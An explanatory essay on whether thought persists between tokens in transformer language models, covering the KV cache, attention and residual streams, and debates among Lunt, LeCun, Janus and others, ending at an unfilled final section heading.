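# Does thought persist between tokens? Human thinking and transformer inference compared

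## How a language model produces each token, and what it keeps

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It computes each token from the text so far, which includes the user's question, any instructions, and whatever the model has already written. People, by contrast, often seem to have a thought before they find words for it, and to keep it in mind while they speak. Some writers conclude that human thinking persists in a way that a model's processing cannot, because only the text passes from one token to the next. Others reply that a model also carries forward many earlier results, or that people speak more word by word than they feel they do.

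Much of this dispute comes from rival descriptions of machinery that is not itself in doubt. Nearly all current language models use the transformer design, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Llama 3 70B, a transformer with about 70 billion learned numbers (its weights), is a convenient example because Meta published its dimensions. Meta released it in 2024, so it is old by the standards of the field.

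### Tokens, layers and the draw

Before the network runs, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words such as "the" get a token each, and rarer words are split into fragments. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the model family, gives an average of 3.94 characters per token for a sample of English text. The vocabulary has 128,256 entries, according to a settings file on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The model has a learned vector, a list of 8,192 numbers, for each entry, and each run starts by looking up the vectors for the tokens in the text.

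Each vector then passes through 80 layers. Engineers call the running vector at a token's position the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the final vector is the sum of the vector originally looked up for the token and everything the layers added.

A layer works in two steps. Attention comes first and brings in information from other positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with learned matrices. To update position $t$, it compares the query at $t$ with the key at every position $s$ up to and including $t$, turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

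$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t} w_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad w_{ts}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query or key, which is 128 in Llama 3 70B. In "The cup fell and it broke", a layer might use this operation to bring information about the cup to the position of "it". Each layer makes many such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads per layer, which share 8 key-value heads. The condition $s\le t$ means that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

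The second step is a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. It expands the 8,192 numbers into 28,672, applies a nonlinear function, compresses the result back to 8,192 and adds it to the residual stream. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes out the whole computation as equations, and attention is the only place in them where one position affects another.

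After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score $z_i$ for every entry $i$ in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

The user or developer sets the temperature $\tau$. At $\tau=1$, the probabilities are those the model learned in training. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. One forward pass is the whole computation from the lookup to the probabilities.

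A short loop of ordinary code outside the network draws each token. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) reprints such a loop from nanoGPT, a small teaching implementation. The loop computes the probabilities, draws a token at random in proportion to them, appends it to the text and repeats. It usually stops when it draws a special end marker, with a length limit as a fallback.

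A model's output joins its input, so the model can work through a problem in writing. To multiply 17 by 24, it may write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68 before giving 408. Chain of thought (CoT) is the usual name for reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Products often hide this text from the user or show a summary, but the model processes its tokens like any others. Each goes through all the layers and becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) describes reasoning workloads as increasing the text per request from about a thousand tokens toward a hundred thousand or a million.

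### What stays after a forward pass

The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka traces two successive passes with the prompt "Time flies". In the first pass, the model processes both tokens at once and computes a key and a value for each token at every layer. The program that runs the model stores these keys and values in the key-value (KV) cache. The model uses the top-layer vector at "flies" to compute the probabilities for the next token. Suppose the token drawn is "fast".

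In the second pass, the only new input is the lookup vector for "fast". Layer 1 computes a query, a key and a value from it. It compares the query with the stored layer-1 keys of "Time" and "flies" and with the new key, then adds the weighted values to the residual stream. The feed-forward step follows. Layer 2 does the same with the stored layer-2 keys and values, and so on up to layer 80. Each layer adds its new key and value to the cache, which Singh calls "write-once per token and read-forever", and leaves the old entries unchanged.

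Most of what the model computed does not survive the pass. For one token in Llama 3 70B, the count comes out as follows.

| Result of one forward pass | Numbers the program keeps | Numbers it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | 163,840 | |
| Queries | | 655,360 |
| Activations inside the feed-forward networks | | 2,293,760 |
| Probabilities for the next token | | 128,256 |

The model discards the queries and feed-forward activations, which alone outnumber the keys and values eighteen to one. Later tokens don't need the queries, because each position uses its own query to read from the context. The feed-forward activations leave a compressed result in the residual stream, from which the next layer computes its keys and values.

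The model discards the probabilities once a token is drawn. Say that "fast" had a probability of 40 percent, "by" had 35, and "fast" was drawn. The second pass receives only the vector for "fast" as its new input, the same vector it would receive if "fast" had been nearly certain. In *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) regard this as a waste. They blended the drawn token with the discarded distribution and fed the mixture back in, which improved several models' performance on mathematics and coding without further training. Even in the standard scheme, some information about "by" may persist, because the layers that worked towards those probabilities stored keys and values that later positions can read, though a result produced in one layer is available only to higher layers.

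The storage figure follows from the design. A key and a value, in 80 layers, with 8 heads of 128 numbers each, make

$$2\times 80\times 8\times 128 = 163{,}840$$

numbers. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, that is 327,680 bytes, about 328 kilobytes for every token. Singh works out that a text of 128,000 tokens takes 42 gigabytes, on top of 140 gigabytes for the weights. The token that re-enters at the bottom is tiny by comparison. A choice among 128,256 equally likely options carries $\log_2 128{,}256\approx 17$ bits, and a predictable token carries less. The cache entry for the same token takes up 2.6 million bits, some 150,000 times as many.

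That ratio depends a good deal on engineering choices. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives 516 kilobytes per token for the largest Llama 3.1 model and 70 for DeepSeek-V3, which is a bigger model but compresses its stored keys and values. The ratio also compares only storage space, so it does not show that the cache holds 150,000 times as much information as the text. In one exact sense, the cache holds no information beyond what is in the text.

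### Why storing and recomputing give the same output

Without a cache, the program would have to run all of "Time flies fast" through the model on the second pass. The condition $s\le t$ ensures that the keys and values for "Time" and "flies" would be the same as before. In layer 1, the result at "flies" depends only on the lookups for "Time" and "flies". Layer 2 receives those results, so its own result at "flies" also depends only on those two tokens, and the same is true of every layer above. The program can therefore save the old keys and values or recompute them, whichever is more efficient.

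Write $x_1,\dots,x_t$ for the tokens so far, $C_t$ for the cache after processing them and $p_{t+1}$ for the probabilities of the next token. Then there are two ways to write the model down:

$$p_{t+1}=F(x_1,\dots,x_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad (C_t,\;p_{t+1})=G(C_{t-1},\;x_t)$$

On the left, the model recomputes everything from the context, while on the right it keeps a state and updates it with each token. If $G$ starts with an empty cache and is applied $t$ times, the result is $F$. Krishnamurthy writes the model both ways, first as a function of the tokens in its context window and then as a process whose state is the cache and whose only new input is the drawn token. So someone who says a model "recomputes from the context" and someone who says it "keeps a state" agree about the function. They could still disagree about how a particular program carries it out, and there the second person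 is usually right, since practically all production software uses the cache.

Kfir and Kfir (2026) state in *KV-LTM* that, for the equality to be exact, the two runs need the same weights, the same complete sequence of tokens, the same position numbers and the same rules about which positions may draw on which. Programs sometimes break the completeness condition by deleting the cache entries of old tokens to save memory. The remaining entries were computed while the old tokens were still in view, so a fresh run over the remaining text alone would produce different ones.

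Qasim and colleagues tested the equality directly. Six small models, with between 135 million and 4 billion weights, each wrote 30 tokens with a cache and then again with full recomputation at every step, always taking the most probable token. All 30 tokens matched in all six models, and recomputation took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. Thirty tokens is a short run, but the argument from the equations does not depend on length or model size, so the test mostly confirms that real software matches the equations.

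On real hardware, rounding adds a complication. Computers store numbers at limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) gives an example: a computer evaluates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. Cached and uncached runs can add their numbers in different orders, so their results can differ.

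In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared cached and uncached runs of three models on school mathematics problems. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two versions wrote different text in all 31,500 pairs. Chodavarapu and Xu conclude that caching and recomputation are not equivalent in practice. In 32-bit arithmetic, on 600 problems per model, no tokens changed. The 32-bit result deserves more trust, because the gaps in the main 16-bit runs look too large for rounding alone. Most of those pairs differed from the first generated token, yet when the researchers compared the two precisions directly, the 16-bit version flipped only about 1 percent of the time. Some other difference between the cached and uncached set-ups may have contributed.

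Researchers at Thinking Machines, an AI company, showed the effect of rounding by sending a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses varied because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and the batch size alters the order of addition. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical. Rounding can therefore change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, and from that point on the texts and everything computed from them differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models these differences can grow into quite different chains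 of thought. They are accidental effects of arithmetic, however, and not a hidden store of content that the text leaves out.

The cache therefore adds no information to the weights and the text, since anyone who has both can rebuild it. It saves the model from repeating computation. On this basis, Kfir and Kfir propose storing a personal assistant's old conversations as both text and cache, and treating the text as the real record. They estimate that a user who produces 30,000 tokens a day would generate 49 megabytes of text and between 0.34 and 3.6 terabytes of cache per year. If the cache is lost, the assistant can rebuild it by rereading the text.

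Qasim and colleagues call the cache "entirely redundant", which is right in that it adds no information to the text, though it is easy to read too much into the phrase. A program without a cache must first rebuild the same keys and values, and the newest position then uses them just as it would use stored ones. Removing the cache therefore makes the model slower, but the newest position still draws on those keys and values rather than on the text alone.

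### Five things "persistent thought" can mean

The claim that thought persists between tokens can mean several things, and knowing how a model produces tokens is enough to decide whether some of them are true, but not all.

The most modest claim is that results computed at one position stay available, so later positions can use them without recomputing them. Keys and values are designed to make this possible. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models make much use of it.

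A standard transformer adds entries to its cache and never changes existing ones. This rules out the stronger claim that the model revises a single state over time, the way a chess player revises their view of a position while looking at it. A reader who sees the word "bank" and learns six words later that the story is about a river can go back and correct the picture. In the transformer, the entries at "bank" stay the same, and any correction has to be stored at later positions. Some newer models do have a state that they revise. *Minima-KV* (2026) describes Qwen3.6-27B as having three recurrent layers for every full-attention layer, and each recurrent layer updates a fixed-size state with each token. That state is also determined by the text and the weights.

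"Persistence" sometimes also means processing that continues without output, as when a person thinks something over in silence. A language model does no processing between forward passes. If someone saved its cache to disk and restored it a month later, the model would produce the next token as though no time had passed. The model does some silent processing within each forward pass, which goes through 80 layers in Llama 3 70B. Looped transformers extend this processing by running the same layers several times before producing each token.

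In planning, an early decision governs later words. A poet, for example, may choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it. A transformer could in principle compute something about a word ten tokens ahead at an early position and store it in the keys and values, where later positions can read it. The design neither requires this nor rules it out. A stored result counts as a plan only if it changes later words. Availability alone is not enough, because the result might concern only the words already written.

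Finally, a persistent thought might be a private state that the words so far do not determine. A friend asked to think of a number between 1 and 100 and then say "ready" could say it with either 37 or 62 in mind. When a language model answers "ready" to the same request, the text and the weights fully determine its cache. If the cache encodes a number, every rerun on the same text will encode the same one, rounding aside. Chance enters only when a token is sampled, and that token then becomes part of the text. The text includes any chain of thought that the product hides, so a number written there is private from the user but still determined by the words. Standard transformers therefore have no private state in this sense. They may well have one in a looser sense, because the text can determine a state without making it legible. Someone who read all of the text still could not say what the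 163,840 numbers cached for each token encode.

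## The view that only the written text carries forward

If the text and the weights determine everything a standard transformer computes, it is easy to conclude that only the text carries forward. The LessWrong essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* states outright that a model has no hidden "mind state" with slots for things such as John or the banana, and that any concepts or strategies that arise during a forward pass "are cleared at each step". The essay defends language models, so one can hold this view and still think that this limitation does little harm, but Taylor Lunt, a programmer, thinks that it does a great deal.

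### One word every ten seconds

Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) responds to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Lunt first divides thinking into shallow and deep. Shallow thinking includes casual conversation, recall, and conscious step-by-step work, so long arithmetic counts as shallow even if it feels hard. In deep thinking, the unconscious mind makes a new and useful connection, like the one behind a clever joke or a research idea. Lunt thinks language models are good at shallow thinking and terrible at deep thinking.

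His follow-up, *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking*, makes this distinction more precise. Chess has at least $10^{120}$ possible games, and perhaps $10^{40}$ without the obvious blunders. Even the smaller number is too many to search, so players rely on patterns that rule out most of them. Discovering such a pattern takes deep thinking, but applying it takes only shallow thinking. The Go program AlphaGo Zero discovered its patterns in training, over millions of games against itself. Lunt estimates that playing one game takes 10 to 100 billion times less computation than that training. He compares a language model answering a question to AlphaGo Zero playing a game, but thinks a hard new problem calls for something more like AlphaGo Zero's training.

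Lunt blames the architecture, starting with its fixed depth. His example is GPT-3, which has 96 layers, so a calculation that needs many more sequential steps than that does not fit into one forward pass. A commenter objected that the brain is shallow too. A neuron takes about a millisecond to influence its neighbours and a conscious reaction takes about 200 milliseconds, which leaves time for at most 200 neurons in a row. Lunt replied that nobody does deep thinking in 200 milliseconds. That seems right, and it shows that he cares less about the number of layers than about the brain's ability to keep recirculating signals for as long as a problem takes.

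People often return to an earlier idea when the one they are exploring leads nowhere. In a transformer's forward pass, information moves only upward through the layers, so layer 50 cannot send anything back to layer 49. When the pass ends, the next one starts again at the bottom layer. Lunt says that the model's working memory is "completely wiped" at this point.

Lunt illustrates this with a thought experiment. Someone has to solve a deep problem but must stop every ten seconds, write down one word, and lose all conscious and unconscious memory of the problem. They start the next ten seconds with only the words written so far. They lose any half-formed abstractions and the sense of which approaches looked promising and which had already failed, because a single word can't hold all that. Lunt writes that "this is how LLMs work."

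The comparison is wrong if taken literally, because the keys and values of earlier tokens remain available, but much of the argument still holds. Suppose a model computes a result in layer 40 at one token. The next token can read that result only from layer 41 upwards. If it builds on the result there, the token after that can use the new result only from layer 42 upwards. A chain of dependent steps therefore climbs at least one layer per step, and an 80-layer model soon runs out of layers. To continue, the model has to get its result back to layer 1, and the only route is the sampled token, which carries at most 17 bits. Stored vectors can inform every step of a long chain of reasoning, but a long enough chain still has to pass through the text.

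Chain of thought carries information forward through the written text. Lunt calls it a "hack" that partly makes up for the missing way back, since a model can write that its last approach was wrong and then try another. He considers it a poor substitute because words can convey only a little of what an unconscious search turns up. He also doubts that recurrence across tokens, which he calls "neuralese", would fully solve the problem. He argues that each step would still lose information unless the vector passed on were about as large as the model's entire intermediate state.

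### Whether the cache is part of the model

The essayist Gwern Branwen has compared transformers to the main character of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and tattoos he has left himself. Branwen was replying to a writer who had said that models forget all their internal calculations between tokens, then retracted the claim because of the KV cache. Branwen considered the cache a quibble, since it works only because the stored results are the same as those a fresh run would produce. Mathematically, the model might as well be processing the text for the first time at every token. He contrasted this with recurrent neural networks, an older design that passes an evolving state from step to step. Such a network can start a second reading of a text in the state it was in at the end of the first.

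The comparison to *Memento* works well when something drops out of the text, because the model keeps no trace of it. It is less accurate about how the model uses the text that remains. The man in the film has to guess what he meant by a note and can guess wrong, whereas a transformer gets back exactly the keys and values it had before.

Robin Sloan, a novelist and programmer, reaches a similar position by asking what the word "model" refers to. In *Where is it like to be a language model?* (2026), he prints the short loop that generates text and marks the one line that runs the network. The rest is ordinary code that anyone can follow, so he concludes that the model is the forward pass and that the loop lies outside it. A forward pass cannot detect whether it is inside a loop.

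Sloan rejects the objection that the passes work together as bees do, and that the swarm is the real organism. He answers that a bee on its own reveals little about the life of bees, while a single forward pass is useful by itself, since people would still consult a language model that could reply with only one token. He calls the cache "normal computer" because a model without one gives the same response, only more slowly.

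That last argument makes Sloan's boundary between the model and what lies outside it hard to defend. Without a cache, each forward pass computes the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, and his definition counts that work as part of the model. A cache lets the pass read the same keys and values from storage, which he puts outside the model. Switching the cache on or off would therefore move the boundary.

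Sloan is more persuasive on planning. Some people argue that a model must be more than a forward pass because it can prepare a rhyme in advance. He replies that predicting the next token already involves looking ahead, since nobody can choose a word sensibly without some idea of what may follow. A model learns to look ahead even in its initial training, when it only predicts the next token of existing text. If he is right, a model could have a plan at every token without carrying it forward, because each pass might work out the same rhyme again.

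### Planning before speaking

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, denies that language models plan their answers at all. He says that his thinking about a mathematical concept is much the same whether he is going to express it in French or English, and that imagining a water bottle turned by 90 degrees has nothing to do with language. He allows an exception for puns, where his thinking does depend on the language. He concludes that people do most of their thinking at a more abstract level, and that we "plan our answer before we produce it". A language model, he argues, just produces one word after another, like someone absorbed in a task who answers an easy question without paying attention.

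This evidence comes from introspection, and it supports less than LeCun concludes. A thought could be the same in French and English without being complete before the first word, and a language model could have language-neutral representations too.

LeCun gives a more technical version in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika. He says people use a mental model of the world to predict the results of their actions, and search for a sequence of actions that reaches their goal. But he says "there's no search in a pure LLM." Some systems do search, by having a language model write many candidate answers and a second network pick the best, but he doesn't count these as pure language models. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he told an investor in his new company, AMI Labs, that chain of thought is a "very, very inefficient" way to approach reasoning. AMI Labs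 is building an alternative to language models, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

LeCun has also argued that mistakes accumulate. Once a model has written something false, the falsehood is part of its input. If every token has a probability $e$ of going wrong and nothing ever gets repaired, the chance that $n$ tokens are all right is

$$(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, the chance of a text with no errors is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and under 1 percent for 5,000. A commenter on *Contra LeCun* pointed out that models which reason in writing can notice a wrong answer and correct it, so the chance of a right final answer can go up as the text gets longer. The formula assumes that mistakes are never corrected, but they stay in the text, where the model can find them.

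### From the mechanism to a forecast

Lunt also predicted that by the end of 2027, AI still would not "generate important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident". This prediction could be wrong even if he is right about what passes from one token to the next, and his own concessions show how.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered the thought experiment with a variation. He described a person whose short-term memory, but not long-term memory, vanishes every ten seconds, and whose brain implant lets them think text into a file they can always see. He said this would be miserable at first, but after years of practice the person would learn to think through the text, less efficiently than other people but far better than at the start. Lunt, replying under the name talelore, agreed that "in theory there is nothing wrong" with wiping memory at every step, and accepted that such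 a design could in theory produce a superhuman programmer. He still objected that it would waste a lot of computation on repeated work. Kokotajlo didn't dispute this, but pointed out that the first aeroplanes were also very poor.

In the follow-up essay, Lunt goes further, saying that a model with a written scratchpad could in theory solve any problem. It could learn chess from nothing by writing out game after game and noting what it learned, though this would take an absurd amount of time and money. He argues that recurrence or neuralese would only make "a flawed process" more efficient. By early 2026 he was emphasizing a different limit, that a model's weights do not change while it works on a problem. This claim is about learning and would hold even if every vector persisted from token to token.

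Later events have cast doubt on the forecast. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day, and it passed. OpenAI had already released a solution in September to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

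Lunt has a possible defence, because the proof may not meet his condition for giving AI credit for a breakthrough. He said in the comments that it would have to work "by itself". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and moving on to one in which he might be able to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is still hard to reconcile with Lunt's reasons for the forecast. A guided search does not look much like an accident. Lunt had also found language models "fundamentally useless" for exploring new ideas, and a suggestion that helps to settle a problem after 167 years is the kind of insight he thought they could not supply.

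This criticism applies less to LeCun, because he told Gamble that language models do work for coding and mathematics, where manipulating symbols is "the substrate of reasoning". But that is hard to reconcile with his remarks in 2024, when he used a mathematical concept as one of his main examples of thinking that has nothing to do with language.

The proofs are much weaker evidence about the mechanism. Current models write long chains of thought on hard problems, and developers often run them in teams that exchange results as text. Such a system can get past the limits of a single forward pass by writing more. Lunt accepted this in principle but was wrong about how far it would go by 2026. The same success is just as compatible with the rival view that stored vectors carry much of the thinking and the text only part of it. The Riemann case also involved a mathematician who had been drawn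 to the problem since his student days and could keep the plan in his head between sessions.

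## The view that a model's thinking carries over in its stored vectors

Commenters on Lunt's post objected to his claim that a model's working memory is wiped after every token. One pointed to the KV cache and said that nothing is wiped. Lunt replied that the cache is just an optimization. To illustrate the loss he meant, he imagined a huge future model in which a single feed-forward network could work out a cure for cancer. Given the words "the cure for cancer", the network computes the cure, but its output is too narrow to hold it, so most of the result is lost. When the next token arrives, the network has to compute the cure again.

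Radford Neal, a statistician and machine-learning researcher, answered that attention does bring the outputs of earlier computation to the current position, where the next feed-forward network can work on them. Without that, he said, performance would be atrocious. Another commenter put the point layer by layer. Write $r_t^{\,n}$ for the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $n$, and $f_n$ for everything layer $n$ computes. Then

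$$r_t^{\,n}=r_t^{\,n-1}+f_n\left(r_1^{\,n-1},\dots,r_t^{\,n-1}\right)$$

The inputs to layer $n$ include the results of layer $n-1$ at every earlier position. The commenter said that the model might never attend to an earlier conclusion again, but that the conclusion will "always be there for the taking".

### Two information highways

Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, makes the same reply in *How information flows through transformers*, an essay posted on X in 2025. It describes two highways for information. The residual stream runs vertically, up through the layers at one position, and the keys and values run horizontally, from earlier positions to later ones at the same layer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a condensed version of this account in an experiment on whether models can report their own internal states.

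To reach a point $n$ layers higher and $m$ positions later, information has to make $n$ moves up and $m$ moves to the right, in any order. The number of routes is the number of ways to choose which of the $m+n$ moves go up:

$$\binom{m+n}{n}=\frac{(m+n)!}{m!\,n!}$$

That gives 3 routes for one layer and two positions, and 184,756 for ten layers and ten positions. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the count passes $10^{80}$ within a few hundred positions. That is a common estimate for the number of atoms in the visible universe.

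None of these routes goes through a sampled token, so the count is a good answer to the view that everything must pass through the text. A later position can also get the same early material at different stages of processing. For example, it might read a word in nearly unprocessed form from a low layer, and also read the result of ten layers of processing at that word's position.

The size of the number is much less informative. All 184,756 routes run through the same grid of 11 by 11 points, so the count is a poor measure of how much information the grid can carry. Janus argues that the capacity is also large, because the value vectors pass on the residual stream without much reduction in size. But in Llama 3 70B, the values a layer stores for one position come to 1,024 numbers, an eighth of the size of the residual stream. No single layer passes on the whole vector, though the 80 layers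 can each pass on a different 1,024 numbers, so a lot of information may still get across.

The number of routes also doesn't depend on anything the model has learned. An untrained transformer with random weights, which writes gibberish, has exactly as many routes as a trained one of the same size. A route is counted even when its attention weight is close to zero and it carries practically nothing. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) traces individual predictions back through the network and keeps only the most important connections, which is more informative than counting every route.

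Janus accepts that how models use this freedom is a separate question. Janus also suggests that transformers probably experience memory as continuous in time, much as people do, but the number of routes is not evidence for this claim.

### Why training favours vectors that help later tokens

The routes are useful only if earlier positions have stored information that later positions can use, and ordinary training pushes them to do so. In the first stage of training, a model predicts every next token of an existing text. The training program adds up the prediction errors $L_j$ at all positions $j$. It then computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each number on the total error, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

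A vector $r_i$ at position $i$ affects the prediction made there. Because later positions read from it through attention, it affects their predictions too. Its gradient therefore has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}=\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial r_i}+\sum_{j>i}\frac{\partial L_j}{\partial r_i}$$

In the text "The capital of France, which has two million residents, is Paris", the token after "France" is a comma, which the model can predict without knowing the capital. But if the model predicts the token after "is" badly, the error sends a gradient back through attention to "France", pushing the model towards storing something about Paris there. The gradient cannot travel back through the words in between, because the training text fixes them. So in this stage of training, later errors can shape what the model stores at earlier positions but not what it writes there.

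In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine tested this on an artificial task. A small two-layer transformer read a series of random numbers. At each step, it usually had to repeat the current number, but with probability $p$ it had to give the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers instead. Computing each sine as its number arrives and adding the results later is much easier than computing ten sines at once, even though the current answer never depends on the sine of the current number.

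The transformer learned to compute the sines in advance. Wu and his colleagues then trained a second one "myopically", blocking the gradients from later errors to earlier positions. With $p$ at 0.3, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, while always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The difference was still large with $p$ at 0.01 (0.096 against 1.10), even though about 90 percent of the sines were never used at this setting.

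The result was weaker on real text. Small GPT-2-type models lost little from myopic training, so most of what they stored for later was already useful for the next token. Wu and colleagues call such information breadcrumbs, and call work done specifically for later tokens pre-caching. Pre-caching became more important as models grew, and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion weights, far fewer than current models have. The distinction doesn't matter much for the dispute with Lunt, because later positions can read a breadcrumb as easily as something stored specifically for them.

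Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, give another reason why stored vectors can hold information that becomes useful later. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute something because it helps at some positions, it will tend to compute it at others where it doesn't help yet. They trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and studied how it came to hold information about squares with no bearing on the next move. Shared weights contributed most, while prediction errors at later moves contributed less, but still clearly.

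On another task, models needed the gradient from later errors. The first half of each text was random, and the second half repeated the token that had most often followed "A". A two-layer model has to mark each token that comes after an "A" and later look for the marks. The marks don't help predict the random tokens, and the myopic models never learned the task.

### Results only move up

The equation for $r_t^{\,n}$ also shows that Lunt's complaint is partly right, because layer $n$ can read only the output of layer $n-1$ at earlier positions.

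In Lunt's example, some layer's feed-forward network classifies a text as definitely hostile and possibly political. Hostility seems more important, so the layer's output omits the weak signal for politics. When the next word turns out to be "Trump", the layer must detect from scratch that the text is about politics. Lunt said that in another architecture, something like a brain area for politics would already have been slightly active when the word arrived.

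Suppose this happens in layer 20 of an 80-layer model. If layer 20 leaves the hunch out of its output, the hunch is lost for the current word as well as later ones, since layer 21 at the same position has no access to it either. If layer 20 adds even a weak trace of it to the residual stream, layer 21 can build that trace into the key and value for that position. When the model then processes "Trump", layers 1 to 20 can't read the hunch, although they can read the earlier words and may arrive at it again. Layer 21 can read it directly, which leaves 60 layers, including that one, to use it.

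A third commenter made roughly this point, and Lunt replied that the network would then have to get deeper as the text got longer, because each word would need one more layer than the last. This is true only if each judgement depends on the previous one. If 500 words each give a separate hint of politics at layer 20, layer 21 at the next word can combine all 500, because attention reads from every position at once.

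Some problems do have the dependence Lunt had in mind. In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) had small transformers track an agent on a grid as it stepped forward or turned left or right. The effect of a step depends on which way the agent is facing and whether it has reached an edge, and both depend on all the earlier moves. If the model keeps a running record of the agent's position, it has to compute each update at least one layer above the previous one. The transformer gave the right position 68 percent of the time after 100 moves. Fan and colleagues also built a version in which even the lowest layer could read a mixture of the results from all layers at earlier tokens, and it was right every time.

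A transformer can sometimes avoid the climb through its layers by not keeping a running record. To find the net effect of eight turns, it can combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs, then combine the two results, which takes three rounds instead of eight. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) cites a proof that for a broad class of tracking problems, the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the length, so doubling the text adds a fixed number of layers. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. A transformer can also recompute the whole solution at each token. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes two-layer transformers that do this because they have too few layers to pass a running total along.

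When no such shortcut is available, a result from the top layer can get back to layer 1 only as a sampled token. Mozer and colleagues admit that chain of thought can return results this way, but call it a "cop out" for the small inferences that people make without noticing. In their example, a man called Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. A user asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, whether Fred should wear boots or sandals, and got advice against sandals for fishing at a river bank. When the user then asked if Fred was likely to find a cash machine at this bank, the answer was that this was highly likely.

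Mozer and colleagues attribute the mistake to the upward flow of information. Other researchers had found that, in a smaller Google model, the vector at "bank" was ambiguous in the low layers and represented the river meaning only higher up. At later tokens, the low layers have no access to that resolved meaning, so they use the usual association between banks and cash. This may be part of the explanation, but the model's first answer had contained the words "river bank", so the right meaning was already in the text and available to layer 1 when the model got the second question wrong. Mozer and colleagues also say that newer and more powerful models make this error much less often.

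### A single state that the network revises

Lunt's alternative, with politics already slightly active when the next word arrives, is close to what a recurrent network does. It has one state $s_t$ of fixed size and updates it with each input $x_t$:

$$s_t=f(s_{t-1},x_t)$$

The hunch would be part of $s_{t-1}$, so the network could use it from the start of processing "Trump". It could also keep revising the hunch for as long as the text continued, without running out of layers. But one of Lunt's critics pointed out that an unlucky revision might erase important information from a recurrent network's state, which cannot happen to a transformer's stored vectors.

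Fan and colleagues compared the two kinds of failure. Their models read programs of 100 simple statements that set variables, raised or lowered them by one, or printed them. Some statements raised or lowered a variable only if another variable had a certain value. One of the models was an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned controls over what it keeps.

| Model | Accuracy with 3 variables | Accuracy with 5 variables |
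|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 33.7% | 37.5% |
| LSTM | 82.8% | 32.1% |
| Transformer with feedback from higher layers | 99.1% | 92.6% |

The ordinary transformer did badly even with three variables, and doubling its layers from four to eight only raised its score to 47.4 percent. The LSTM handled three variables but not five, since it had to fit all of them into one vector. The feedback version did well on both because it keeps a separate vector for each past token, as a transformer does, and lets the lowest layer read results from the highest. These were small models on an artificial task, and a current model would write out the intermediate values. Still, the results suggest that Lunt and his critics were each right about the weakness they saw in the other design.

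The feedback version gives up a large practical advantage, parallel training. An ordinary transformer can process all the positions of a training text at once because no layer has to wait for a higher layer's result at an earlier position. Mozer and colleagues argue that any network able to track an arbitrary changing state indefinitely must give up at least some of this parallelism.

### What was left of the disagreement

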